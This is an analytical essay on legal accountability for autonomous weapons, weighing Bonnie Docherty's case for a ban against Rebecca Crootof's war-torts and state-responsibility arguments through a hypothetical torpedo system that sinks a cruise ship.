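# Replies to Bonnie Docherty's accountability gap argument, and Rebecca Crootof's war torts proposal

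## Docherty's argument that no one would be held responsible

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human decision. Some are already in service. Israel's Harpy, a flying munition, searches for enemy radars and chooses which one to attack, and the person who launches it does not know which it will be. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) counts the Harpy among the autonomous weapons that armed forces already own. The International Committee of the Red Cross called such weapons "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper for a treaty conference in November 2026.

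A court can try a soldier who deliberately kills a civilian, but there may be no one to try when an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully. Lawyers use the term "accountability gap" for cases where a weapon causes unlawful harm and the law can hold no person responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the problem in 2007 and concluded that armies should not use machines if no one could fairly be held responsible for what they do.

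Bonnie Docherty is a lawyer who teaches at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and advises Human Rights Watch, an international campaigning organisation, on arms. According to Human Rights Watch's profile *Bonnie Docherty*, she helped negotiate the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions and the 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons.

Docherty was the lead author of *Mind the Gap*, which Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published in April 2015, just before a United Nations meeting on the subject in Geneva. She argues that a machine cannot be guilty of a crime, that the people around it usually lack the state of mind a crime requires, and that civil suits against the armed forces or the manufacturer would fail. She concludes that states should ban the weapons.

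Docherty's argument covers only "fully autonomous weapons", which act without meaningful human control. Meaningful human control is the degree of human judgment over targets and attacks that campaigners want the law to require, though states and scholars disagree about its exact content. Her definition includes weapons whose human supervision is too limited to matter, but not those whose operator reviews each target and has a real power of veto. In 2015 she held that no fully autonomous weapon yet existed. Crootof and the Red Cross define autonomous weapons more broadly and say they already exist.

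### The law and the test case

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It does not forbid every civilian death, which matters when deciding what counts as a defective weapon.

A war crime is a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which an individual bears criminal liability. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, lists examples such as directing an attack at civilians or killing a soldier who has surrendered. A war crime requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, which lawyers call mens rea. A person is reckless if they see that a harmful result is possible and accept it. Ordinary negligence, which is failing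 to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen, is generally not enough for a war crime.

A year after Docherty published her argument, Crootof described an accident that tests it. A marine autonomous weapon armed with torpedoes patrols a preset area to attack anything it identifies as an enemy warship. It sinks a cruise ship, killing everyone aboard. No one intended this or was reckless.

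Crootof distinguishes the accident from what she calls the easy cases. Existing law can convict a programmer who builds a system to massacre civilians, or an officer who recklessly releases one in a city when it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Her "hard case" is a serious violation by an autonomous weapon when no human acted intentionally or recklessly. The cruise ship example is designed as a hard case, so it excludes anyone whom existing law could convict.

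### What accountability is for

Docherty holds that accountability has to deter future violations, punish past ones and recognise the victim as someone whom another person has wronged. The rest of her argument depends on this standard, which requires more than compensating victims' families.

Docherty's case for deterrence assumes that people weigh the likely penalty for an offence against its benefit. Punishment then discourages the offender and others who hear of it, if they know of the risk in advance. Her case for retribution is that someone who violates another person's rights treats those rights as unimportant, and convicting the offender publicly rejects that view. A conviction also places the blame on a particular person, which she thinks helps after a war because blaming a whole people invites revenge and makes reconciliation harder.

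Docherty grants that compensation can restore some of the moral balance between the parties and help victims resume their lives after an injury, but she does not regard it as a goal of accountability in the strict sense. A government can pay a family without anyone admitting a wrong, and Docherty denies that compensation can replace the other aims.

She also appeals to legal duties. The Fourth Geneva Convention and its first Additional Protocol oblige states to prosecute the gravest war crimes, and human rights treaties give victims a right to an effective remedy. The duty to prosecute gives her argument little support when no one had mens rea, because there is then no war crime to prosecute. The right to a remedy also covers violations that are not crimes, so it does not always require a trial. In the cruise ship case, Docherty's demand for a culprit therefore rests mainly on her view of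 what the victims deserve and what would prevent another sinking.

### Why criminal law would reach no one

Docherty first considers whether the torpedo system itself could be held responsible. She accepts that a machine could carry out the physical part of a war crime, but it could not form an intention, so the mental part would be missing. International criminal courts also try only human beings. Even if states changed that rule, a sentence would be pointless, because a machine cannot suffer from a punishment or learn from it. Docherty sees this situation as new because, until now, a person has always chosen the target, and a court could try that person even when the commanding officer knew nothing.

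Docherty next considers the people who launched the weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether an autonomous weapon is more like a soldier or a tool, but she argues that the choice makes no difference. If it is like a soldier, its commander did not order this attack, and if it is a tool, its operator did not foresee what it would do. Either way, the only human act left to judge is the decision to deploy it, and she holds that this decision is criminal only if the person meant it to lead to a crime. The same reasoning applies to programmers and manufacturers, who may know even less about the circumstances in which the weapon will operate.

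Crootof's standard for guilt is slightly broader, since she holds that recklessness is enough. This would matter if a commander knew that the system often confused ferries with frigates and deployed it anyway, but it does not change the result in the cruise ship case, because she rules out recklessness there too.

Docherty also considers command responsibility, the criminal liability of a superior who knew or had reason to know of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it, and raises four objections to using it here. She also worries that operators and programmers would blame one another, and that prosecutors would struggle to show whose instructions led to the deaths. Crootof gives this last worry little weight because courts routinely settle such questions of fact. She is right that this is a different kind of problem, since difficulty in proving who did something is not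 a gap in the law. The difficulty would also arise only if someone had acted with a guilty mind.

Docherty and Crootof agree on the main point, that there is no war criminal if a war crime requires intent or recklessness and no one had either. This follows almost directly from how Crootof sets up the case. Docherty's larger claim is a prediction about how often such cases would occur. In the press release for the 2015 study, Human Rights Watch (2015) described the unforeseeable or unstoppable attack as "the more common situation", compared with deliberate misuse.

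Nobody has figures for this, but Crootof offers reasons to expect at least some hard cases. Programs with millions of lines of code contain errors, their parts interact in untested ways, and in war an enemy is trying to make them fail. She also cites "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will eventually have accidents, however careful their operators are. These reasons make a sinking like the one she imagines believable, but they do not establish that blameless disasters would outnumber reckless ones.

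### Why civil suits would fail

The families of the dead might sue in civil court, where they would not need to prove a crime. Docherty expects them to face practical obstacles first: expense, distance, the need for technical experts, and a government that treats the software as a state secret. Her legal analysis deals mainly with the United States. She reasons that if victims cannot win in a country so friendly to lawsuits, they are unlikely to win elsewhere. This does not necessarily follow, because a country can welcome suits against companies and still bar them against its armed forces. Docherty herself mentions that Britain's Supreme Court allowed the families of soldiers killed in Iraq to sue their government, although the judges kept its immunity for high-level policy and for decisions in the heat of battle.

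Suppose that the torpedo system belonged to the US Navy. The US government is immune from civil suits unless it consents to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of injury, with exceptions, and Human Rights Watch singles out three that protect the military:

- The discretionary function exception covers policy decisions, which would probably include the choice to use an autonomous weapon.
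- The combatant activities exception covers what the armed forces do in wartime.
- The foreign country exception covers claims that arise abroad.

Government immunity has already defeated a claim much like the one the cruise ship families would bring. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, relatives of the dead passengers sued the United States, and the courts held that the government was immune.

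The manufacturer is the other possible defendant. In 2015, Docherty described two protections for military contractors. One comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a helicopter crash. This protection bars a suit over a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer did not hide a danger it knew about. The other extends the combatant activities exception to contractors, and it shielded the maker of the air-defence system the Vincennes used.

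The U.S. Supreme Court later weakened the second protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026). A Taliban operative who worked for a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan had built a bomb there and killed five people. An injured soldier sued the contractor for negligent supervision, and the lower courts dismissed his claim because it arose from combat activities. The justices disagreed, six to three, holding that the exception does not itself cover contractors and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only where the government directed the very thing the plaintiff complains of.

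This gives the cruise ship families a narrow chance to sue the manufacturer, which Docherty's account did not allow for, but it does not affect the government's immunity. If the Navy had approved exact specifications for the software that misidentified the ship, the manufacturer would probably still be protected. If the specifications did not cover the fault, or the Navy had bought a standard model, a suit might go ahead. However, *Hencely* concerned a contractor that had allegedly disobeyed the military's instructions, and the court left open the possibility of immunity where the conduct at issue is really the military's own decision.

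The families would then have to prove a defect. US law recognises a manufacturing defect when a product departs from its design. Courts often infer one from the failure itself, since brakes, for example, do not normally fail when they work as designed. Docherty argues that this inference fails for autonomous weapons, partly because courts have mostly applied the rule to physical faults and partly because a weapon can kill civilians lawfully while working as designed. The second reason is weak in the cruise ship case, because a system designed to attack warships is not meant to sink a cruise ship. But the families would still have to show whether the software had malfunctioned or had followed its programming in a situation the programmers had not foreseen.

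The second possibility points to a design defect, which is also hard to prove. One test is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, but US courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for this test. Another is whether the product's risks outweigh its benefits and whether a safer alternative design exists. A new kind of weapon may have no comparable design, and the manufacturer can point to the sailors' lives it saves.

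Even a successful civil suit would not satisfy Docherty, because damages send no one to prison and carry less condemnation than a conviction. For a similar reason, she rejects no-fault compensation, which pays victims on proof of harm alone.

### From the gap to a ban

Docherty recommends that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, both by treaty and in their national laws. She considers rules that allow the weapons only in safe settings inadequate, because armies would be tempted to break them in an emergency and every permitted use could produce another death for which no one is held responsible. She cites cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, as a precedent. Even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas, although their defenders used to argue that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty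 desert.

The accountability gap is only one of Docherty's reasons for a ban, so closing it would not answer the others. She also doubts that machines could comply with international humanitarian law, objects morally to letting them decide who dies, and fears an arms race. Governments have so far not followed her advice. On 12 November 2026, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch again urged them to act. Ten days later, Iain Overton wrote in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (2026) that thirteen years of UN talks had produced no binding rules.

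Docherty limits her claim to personal accountability, meaning that of individuals and companies. She concedes that state responsibility, a state's duty to make reparation for its breaches of international law, could attach "relatively easily" to the country using the weapon. In the cruise ship case, her argument therefore implies that no officer or programmer would go to prison and that the families' lawsuits would probably fail, but that the state that sent out the torpedoes would remain responsible under international law.

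Docherty would not accept state responsibility as enough. She allows that it may change how the country behaves, but says it does not punish a specific offender. She also said in Human Rights Watch's press release that calling these killings an "accident" or a "glitch" would trivialise the harm. Crootof, who uses the word "accident", agrees with Docherty that criminal law cannot reach the hard case, but she also thinks it should not, and she rejects the ban.

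## Holding commanders and officials responsible

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military officer can be guilty of a war crime without committing or ordering one. The doctrine applies only if the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures against it. Several writers think the doctrine could extend to a machine's decisions, because it already holds officers responsible for other people's.

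Some of these writers rely on existing law, and only they contradict Docherty's account of the gap. Those who propose a new crime accept that the gap exists and offer a way to close it without a ban.

### Docherty's four obstacles

In the 2015 study for Human Rights Watch, Docherty grants that a fully autonomous weapon resembles a subordinate soldier because it selects its own targets, but argues that the comparison fails at each step of the legal test. Command responsibility requires the subordinate to commit a crime with all its elements, including a guilty mind. A machine cannot have a guilty mind, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

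Even if courts overlooked this, the commander would need to have known about the attack or had reason to know. Commanders would rarely have actual knowledge, because the weapon would have to report its target before firing. To find that a commander had reason to know, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Docherty asks what would count as alarming information about a machine. If one torpedo system mistook a ferry for a frigate, that might be a warning about that unit alone or about every unit with the same software. It is also unclear whether misidentifying a target would be a warning that the weapon might misjudge how much civilian harm is excessive.

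Docherty argues that an autonomous weapon could commit one unlawful act after another, with no one liable, until a commander has some warning. Crootof agrees that the knowledge test for command responsibility suits autonomous weapons poorly. She adds that a weapon's general unpredictability cannot count as a warning, because human soldiers are unpredictable too and commanders would then always be on notice.

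Docherty's other two obstacles are the commander's inability to prevent or punish the act and the lack of effective control over the weapon. Punishing a machine is pointless, and preventing its attack may be impossible if it acts faster than a person can react or has lost contact with its base. She also expects judges who know little about software to believe a commander who says no one could have foreseen the failure. Courts define effective control as the "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct", so the two obstacles largely overlap, and an answer to one mostly answers the other.

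### Replies from existing law

Schmitt and Thurnher's *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), which responds to an earlier Human Rights Watch report on the subject, argues that a person can be responsible for an attack without controlling that particular engagement, because someone decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. An operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack if they release a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants in a place where the two mix. A superior who orders the attack commits the same crime, and a superior who learns of it and does nothing is also liable. Designers are liable only if they built the system specifically to commit a war crime.

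All of these are what Crootof calls easy cases. Schmitt and Thurnher could identify several defendants if the navy sent its torpedo system into a busy shipping lane knowing that it could not tell a liner from a warship, but none in the cruise ship case, where no one acted intentionally or recklessly. Schmitt and Thurnher show that autonomy does not excuse people who misuse a weapon, but Docherty had not claimed that it would excuse those who do so deliberately.

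According to Crootof, Marco Sassóli, a law professor in Geneva, considers a commander's liability for an autonomous weapon closer to direct responsibility than to command responsibility. A document of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe similarly treats the weapon as a tool of the person who commits a war crime with it. This removes Docherty's first obstacle, because no one needs to ask whether a tool has committed a crime. But the prosecution must then prove the commander's own guilty mind. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) points out that even recklessness would not be enough at the International Criminal Court.

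Sassóli also expects machines to improve compliance with the law. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), he argues that a designer in a peaceful workplace is more likely to respect the rules than a frightened soldier on a battlefield. If he is right, much of the care that protects civilians will come from designers, whom Schmitt and Thurnher mostly exempt from liability.

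Buchan and Tsagourias give the most direct answer to Docherty's obstacles. They write about cyber weapons, such as the Stuxnet worm, but most of their reasoning would apply equally to physical weapons such as torpedoes. They regard an autonomous weapon as a subordinate because it operates within a military system of command, and they argue that a commander can be responsible for a subordinate's acts even if the subordinate has no guilty mind. For example, a soldier who kills civilians may have a defence because of mental impairment. In their view, a commander who failed to prevent the killing is still responsible, because the killing is wrongful even if the soldier is not to blame.

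The disagreement is about what command responsibility punishes. If it makes the commander a participant in the subordinate's crime, there has to be a crime, but if it punishes the commander's own neglect of duty, a wrongful act by the subordinate may be enough. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the second reading and cite the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in support. They acknowledge that the Rome Statute is worded differently, since it makes commanders responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes. Their argument would therefore be harder to make at the International Criminal Court.

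Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that a commander can prevent harm before launch by having defects found and fixed and by learning what the weapon can and cannot do. After an unlawful attack, they say, the duty to punish becomes a wider duty to "repress", which a commander can meet by having the fault corrected or withdrawing the weapon from service. In their view, effective control depends on the weapon's design, including whether a person can monitor it and shut it down. They accept that no commander controls a rogue weapon, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own outside its orders.

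The torpedo system was carrying out its order to sink warships and misread what it detected, so it was not rogue in this sense. On this view, the commander could be liable if he should have known of the fault and did not act. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard appears wider than the Yugoslav tribunal's, which required that alarming information had reached the commander. The difference matters because Crootof's hard case rules out intention and recklessness but not negligence. An officer who never asked for test results that a careful officer would have read might be convicted, but one who checked everything and received no warning would not be. The second officer would still have to withdraw the system after the sinking.

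A machine that mistakes a liner for a warship is more like a healthy soldier who makes an honest mistake than like a mentally impaired one. If a wrongful act is enough, as this interpretation holds, a commander could also face trial over a soldier's honest mistake whenever the commander should have foreseen it, which is an awkward result. Buchan and Tsagourias can identify a possible defendant only by making the doctrine much broader than Docherty and Crootof take it to be.

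The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin also defends existing doctrine. Dickinson (2018) reports in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that Ohlin traces command responsibility to the Nuremberg trials, where the instrument of harm was a bureaucracy. He argues that the leader's control over the organisation was what mattered in those trials, and that an autonomous weapon is comparable to a bureaucracy, with independent choices that resemble an official's discretion. Dickinson doubts that control over an office translates easily into control over a complex weapon. Ohlin accepts that the commander must at least have been reckless, so under his argument no one would be convicted in the cruise ship case.

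### Proposals to change the law

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, suggested in 2013 that states might need to amend the rules on command responsibility. He added that commanders would have to understand the weapon's programming well enough to deserve criminal liability. Crootof outlines a possible amended rule, which would apply to a person who had effective control over an autonomous weapon, knew or had reason to know of its tendency to violate international humanitarian law, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop the violations. The machine would not have to commit a crime. The commander of the torpedo system would be liable if earlier patrols had shown that it confused civilian ships with warships, but not if this was its first serious error.

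The law professor Geoffrey Corn would place responsibility higher up, with the military and civilian officials who acquire weapons. Crootof describes Corn's "procurement responsibility" as liability for foreseeable failures in reviewing and validating a weapon. Much of this review process already exists. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher report that US policy requires two legal reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before formal development and one before it enters service, along with tests under realistic conditions that allow for an enemy's actions. Corn would add criminal liability for officials who approve a weapon despite a foreseeable failure.

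This proposal handles Docherty's knowledge problem better than Heyns's does, because the officials who approved the software should have seen the test results, while a commander at sea may know little about it. If the officials approved the torpedo system without testing it near large civilian ships, they could be liable for the harm to the cruise ship. They would not be liable if the tests were thorough and no reasonable test would have found the fault.

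International criminal law puts a person who intends to kill civilians in the same category as one who recklessly risks killing them. Ohlin also suggests that a graded scale of offences would be fairer. Crootof agrees that this would solve the problem of unequal guilt. But a lesser crime of recklessness would not cover the cruise ship case, because nobody in it was reckless. A graded scale would cover that case only if its lowest grade included negligence.

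### Whether negligence should be a war crime

Crootof argues that the proposals to rework command responsibility, including Corn's, amount to a standard of criminal negligence. She objects that negligence belongs in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which puts a price on risky activities that society wants to continue. Courts decide whether someone was negligent by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. She thinks this balancing fits badly with criminal law, which prohibits conduct outright.

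War makes the problem worse, in her view, because fatal accidents are common in it and the law permits some civilian deaths. She cites hundreds of compensation claims against US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan between January 2005 and June 2006, over events such as checkpoint shootings, traffic accidents and warning shots that went wrong. If negligence were a war crime and superiors shared the guilt, "every commander would be a war criminal". Prosecutors would then either bring no cases or choose them for political reasons, and a conviction for a war crime would lose its force. She also does not think states could confine the rule to autonomous weapons, since it would be hard to justify punishing one careless officer and not another because they used different weapons.

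Crootof herself cites several states that already punish careless killing. US military law makes it a crime to cause a death through culpable negligence, and a US military court said in 1979 that the armed forces had a "special need" to punish even simple negligence. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill enemy wounded.

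These examples weaken her claim about "every commander". A state can make negligent killing a crime without treating every officer whose troops cause an accident as a criminal. Lawmakers could also require gross negligence and exclude people who never noticed the risk. Gross negligence covers a person who sees a risk but wrongly trusts existing precautions to prevent the harm. Crootof herself says that tribunals already apply something close to this standard to commanders whose subordinates commit crimes.

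The American examples do not involve war crimes, however, and Crootof notes that a court today would probably find that the German captain had acted intentionally. A soldier convicted of negligent homicide by a US court-martial is not labeled a war criminal, and national military prosecutors face different political pressures from international ones. The danger of selective prosecution therefore remains, but it is a stronger reason for caution about new international crimes than about national ones.

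Crootof also says it would be unjust to convict someone for a machine's unpredictable act. This is persuasive when the person took every reasonable precaution, but less so when an official skipped a basic test, because the official would then be convicted for their own carelessness. A negligence offence could cover the cruise ship case if someone had been careless, but if everyone had taken reasonable care, there would still be no one to convict.

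### Military investigations and discipline

Armed forces can also act against their own members without a criminal trial. Dickinson calls this "administrative accountability" and thinks the debate has neglected it. Commanders can order an inquiry, and its findings can lead to reprimands, removal from command, demotion or loss of pay. The Geneva Conventions require states to suppress all breaches, including those that are not war crimes, and the official commentary accepts disciplinary measures as one way to do this.

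Her main example is the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. An AC-130 gunship killed 42 people there after its crew mistook the hospital for a nearby building that insurgents held. The aircraft had left early, before receiving the list of protected sites, and its video link failed. Senior officers had the list but did not notice that the coordinates they approved were the hospital's. Military investigators concluded that some personnel had violated the law of war but that no one had committed a war crime. The military disciplined sixteen service members, including a general, and the defense secretary ordered reviews of training, rules of engagement and command systems.

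Some human rights organisations wanted prosecutions, and Dickinson concedes that the system has serious weaknesses. The military decides whether to investigate, how much to publish and whom to punish, and the investigators may not be independent. For the families of people killed on the cruise ship, a reprimand would be a poor substitute for a trial. But a naval inquiry would not need to prove intent or recklessness. It could discipline an officer who had loaded an outdated map of shipping lanes. If no one had made a mistake, it could still recommend changes to the software.

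Discipline would satisfy part of Docherty's demand, because it identifies individuals and may deter others. But it falls short of the public condemnation she wants, especially when the armed forces keep the details secret.

### Docherty's answer in 2016

Docherty returned to the subject in Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (December 2016), which replies to sixteen objections to a ban. In reply to the third, she quotes Schmitt and Thurnher's statement that a person may be responsible without controlling a particular engagement. She answers that command responsibility deals with preventing a crime, "not an accident or design defect", and that a commander would often be unable to predict the attack or stop it. This is a good answer for the cruise ship case, but not for the case Schmitt and Thurnher had in mind, in which an operator knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon.

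Docherty's rebuttal on accountability addresses existing law and no-fault compensation, but not procurement responsibility, a crime of negligence or military discipline. Heyns and Corn had already made their proposals, and Crootof had criticised them seven months earlier. To show that a ban is the only solution to the gap, Docherty would need to explain why states could not create a new offence instead. She could reply that a new offence would not cover accidents for which nobody is to blame. That is true, but those accidents are also a problem for her own solution.

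### Meaningful human control

A ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control also requires every permitted weapon to have it. Docherty's 2016 text for Human Rights Watch specifies control "over individual attacks", and its discussion of proportionality helps to explain why. Whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm depends on conditions at the time, so a decision to deploy a weapon cannot replace a decision to attack. An officer who launched the torpedo system on a patrol and left it to choose its targets would not have enough control. The treaty would prohibit such a system or require a person to judge each target.

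Governments have accepted a weaker version of this idea. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) reports that states in the UN weapons talks agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions on the use of force "must be retained". Discussion then moved to what kind of human involvement the law should require, and how much.

Crootof objects that a person can control a weapon without having a guilty mind. A well-trained operator with good information and a thoroughly tested weapon could make a reasonable decision, and the weapon's actions could still amount to a serious violation. Everyone would know who had been in control, but no court could convict that person of a war crime. In the UN talks, India similarly questioned whether meaningful human control was enough to connect autonomy with accountability.

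The Kunduz strike supports her objection, because people chose and approved the target and the investigators still found no war crime. An accident in Iraq in 2003, which Dickinson describes, also supports it. A US Patriot air-defence system mistook a British aircraft for a missile, its human operator accepted the identification, and the system fired and killed the crew.

Docherty can reply that human control removes the cases that trouble her most. If a person has to choose each target, anyone who deliberately attacks civilians can be prosecuted, even if the commander knew nothing. A person watching the cruise ship might also have recognised it and stopped the attack. But if the operator had checked the available information carefully and made the same mistake as the machine, the passengers would have died without anyone committing a war crime.

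## Relying on the existing responsibility of states

Under the law of state responsibility, a state can be held responsible for breaking an international obligation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Before the Nuremberg trials, courts rarely tried individuals for violations in war. Instead, the offending state usually owed reparations to other states. Crootof argues that the rise of war crimes trials has drawn attention away from this older remedy. Some of Docherty's critics want to return to it, which would not require a new treaty.

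### Attribution, breach and reparation

The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, published articles on state responsibility in 2001 after about fifty years of work. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly was still considering them at its eightieth session, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. But governments and courts regularly cite them as a statement of the customary rules.

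Under the articles, a state is responsible if an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. There is no separate criminal responsibility for states, and a state can be responsible even if no one had a guilty mind, unless the obligation itself requires one.

Attribution is easy when a state's own armed forces use the weapon. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, even against orders. The United States has not joined the protocol and holds that a state is not responsible for its soldiers' private acts unless it trained or supervised them badly. That exception would not help a navy whose patrolling torpedo system sank a cruise ship, because a weapon cannot act in a private capacity. Crootof adds that the state is responsible whether the weapon is more like a soldier or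 a tool. Docherty had also said that this choice makes no difference in criminal law, but there it leaves no one to prosecute. Attribution becomes difficult only when a militia or rebel group uses the weapon. A state is then responsible if, for example, the group acted under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the attack as its own.

A responsible state must make full reparation, which can take three forms. Restitution restores the situation that existed before the breach. Compensation is money for damage that restitution cannot repair. Satisfaction covers injury that the other two cannot repair, and may be an acknowledgment of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. The state may also have to guarantee that the breach will not happen again. Nothing could bring back the cruise ship's passengers, so their governments would ask for money, an acknowledgment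 and a promise to correct or withdraw the torpedo system. The commission has now taken up the question of how much compensation is due separately, and the United Nations lists a first report on compensation by the commission's special rapporteur, Mārtiņš Paparinskis.

### Whether the accident was a breach

Attributing the sinking to the state does not establish that it was unlawful. Crootof's hard case assumes a breach, but a government defending itself would not concede one. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and "feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances. If the navy had tested the system thoroughly, kept it away from known shipping lanes and given its crew a way to recall it, the government could argue that it had met this duty and that the sinking was a lawful mistake.

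The passengers' governments could reply that the rule against attacking civilians depends on what was attacked, so an honest mistake is no defence, though lawyers disagree about this. If the governments are right, the attacking state has to pay compensation for the attack on the cruise ship. Otherwise, state responsibility, like the proposed crime of negligence, does not cover cases where everyone was careful.

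Where someone was careless, though, the state is much easier to hold responsible than any officer. Carelessness may be enough to show that the armed forces neglected a feasible precaution, and the claimant does not have to prove which officer was at fault. Small errors by several people can add up to one breach by the state. A state can also be responsible when nobody committed a war crime. The American military's investigators, for example, found that the strike on the hospital in Kunduz involved violations of the law of war but no war crime. But the claimant still needs evidence, and the navy would hold the software, test results and patrol records.

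A state can also break the law before or after an attack. Crootof lists duties to review new weapons, train troops in the law and investigate suspected war crimes. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, considers that failing to investigate certain violations can itself be a breach. A navy that had taken every precaution could therefore still put its government in breach by refusing to investigate the sinking. The government would then owe reparation for the failure to investigate rather than for the deaths.

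### Lives saved against someone to blame

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that armies should not give up weapons that reduce harm on the battlefield merely to uphold "an a priori principle" under which some person has to be answerable every time. Human Rights Watch quotes their phrase.

Suppose that soldiers fighting a certain kind of battle would wrongly kill a hundred civilians, and that autonomous weapons would kill sixty. If no one could be convicted for the sixty deaths, a ban would preserve the possibility of trials, but forty more civilians would die. Anderson and Waxman say that the accountability gap, which their argument leaves open, may be worth accepting.

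This depends on whether the weapons would kill fewer civilians, which Docherty doubts. She also replies, in Human Rights Watch's 2016 answer to the critics, that accountability is more than an abstract principle. Her best reason is deterrence, since it also concerns lives. Commanders who expect no penalty may take more risks, and the sixty deaths could become eighty or more. But the threat of punishment cannot improve the behaviour of people who have already taken every reasonable precaution. In the cruise ship case, Docherty would have to defend the ban on the ground that victims deserve to see someone condemned, and explain why this matters more than the lives the weapons might save.

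State liability could supply some of the missing deterrence. Crootof reports that Daniel Hammond argued in *Autonomous Weapons and the Problem of State Accountability* (2015) that states would then bear the costs of crimes their weapons commit. A government that expects to pay for a sunken liner has a reason to spend more on testing. It also decides which weapons to buy and where to use them, so it can do more to prevent such a loss than the officer on duty.

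A flying accident in 1998 shows how readily people can hold a state responsible without finding a culprit. An American military aircraft on a training flight in Italy cut the line of a cable car, killing twenty people. Charles Robb, a US senator and former marine, urged his colleagues to compensate the families. He said it might never be clear which individual act had caused the accident, but that "ultimate responsibility lies with the United States".

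Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur who suggested changing the rules on command responsibility, also wrote in 2013 that "a stronger emphasis on State as opposed to individual responsibility" might be needed. The same report called for an immediate moratorium on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch 2024). Heyns also held that if no one could be responsible for what a robot did, its use should be considered unlawful. He therefore shared Docherty's demand for responsibility, but was more willing to accept a state's responsibility as sufficient.

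### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War, the American warship USS Vincennes was patrolling the Strait of Hormuz. After gunboats fired on it, the ship pursued them into Iranian waters. It carried Aegis, a new combat system that Crootof classes as an autonomous weapon, although the crew was using it in a mode that required their approval to fire. In Crootof's account, Aegis labelled Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet, as an F-14 fighter. Other data suggested that the aircraft was no threat, but the crew authorised the attack. It killed all 290 people on board, including 66 children.

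Docherty would not call the weapon fully autonomous, because people approved the attack. The case still resembles the sinking of the cruise ship, since a naval system mistook civilians for an enemy and no one went to prison. The relatives' lawsuit, *Koohi v. United States*, failed because American courts held the government immune from lawsuits over combat activities.

Iran had more success than the families. It took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, and asked for a declaration, an order to stop unlawful conduct and reparation. It alleged breaches of several treaties and of the UN Charter's rule against the use of force. A government acting for the cruise ship's passengers could likewise rely on rules outside international humanitarian law, which might avoid some of the argument about feasible precautions.

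The United States denied that the court had jurisdiction, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

Docherty cites the case as an example of immunity, while Crootof cites it to show that states may be willing to pay. Both are right because they describe different legal routes. The families could not win as plaintiffs, but they received money eight years after the attack, once a government had pressed the claim.

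Crootof thinks the United States objected to moral blame more than to paying. The United States had offered compensation within days, while Iran was calling the attack a "massacre" and a "criminal act". Her explanation is plausible, but a government might also settle to avoid a judgment against it. The families received compensation without the acknowledgment that satisfaction can include, and no court ruled on whether the attack had been unlawful.

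The settlement also depended on Iran's determination to pursue the case. If a passenger's government were weak, or allied with the state that owned the torpedo system, it might never make a claim. The family could not easily sue in another country's courts instead. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, the International Court of Justice held that states are immune from such suits even over serious violations of international law.

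### Docherty's answer and the right to a remedy

Docherty objects that relying on the state punishes no particular offender. Her 2015 study for Human Rights Watch quotes the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". This is a powerful objection to letting a state's payment replace a guilty officer's trial. But the 2001 articles leave individual responsibility intact, so the officer could still be tried after the state paid. And when no one has committed a crime, as in the cruise ship case, there is no offender for the state to shield.

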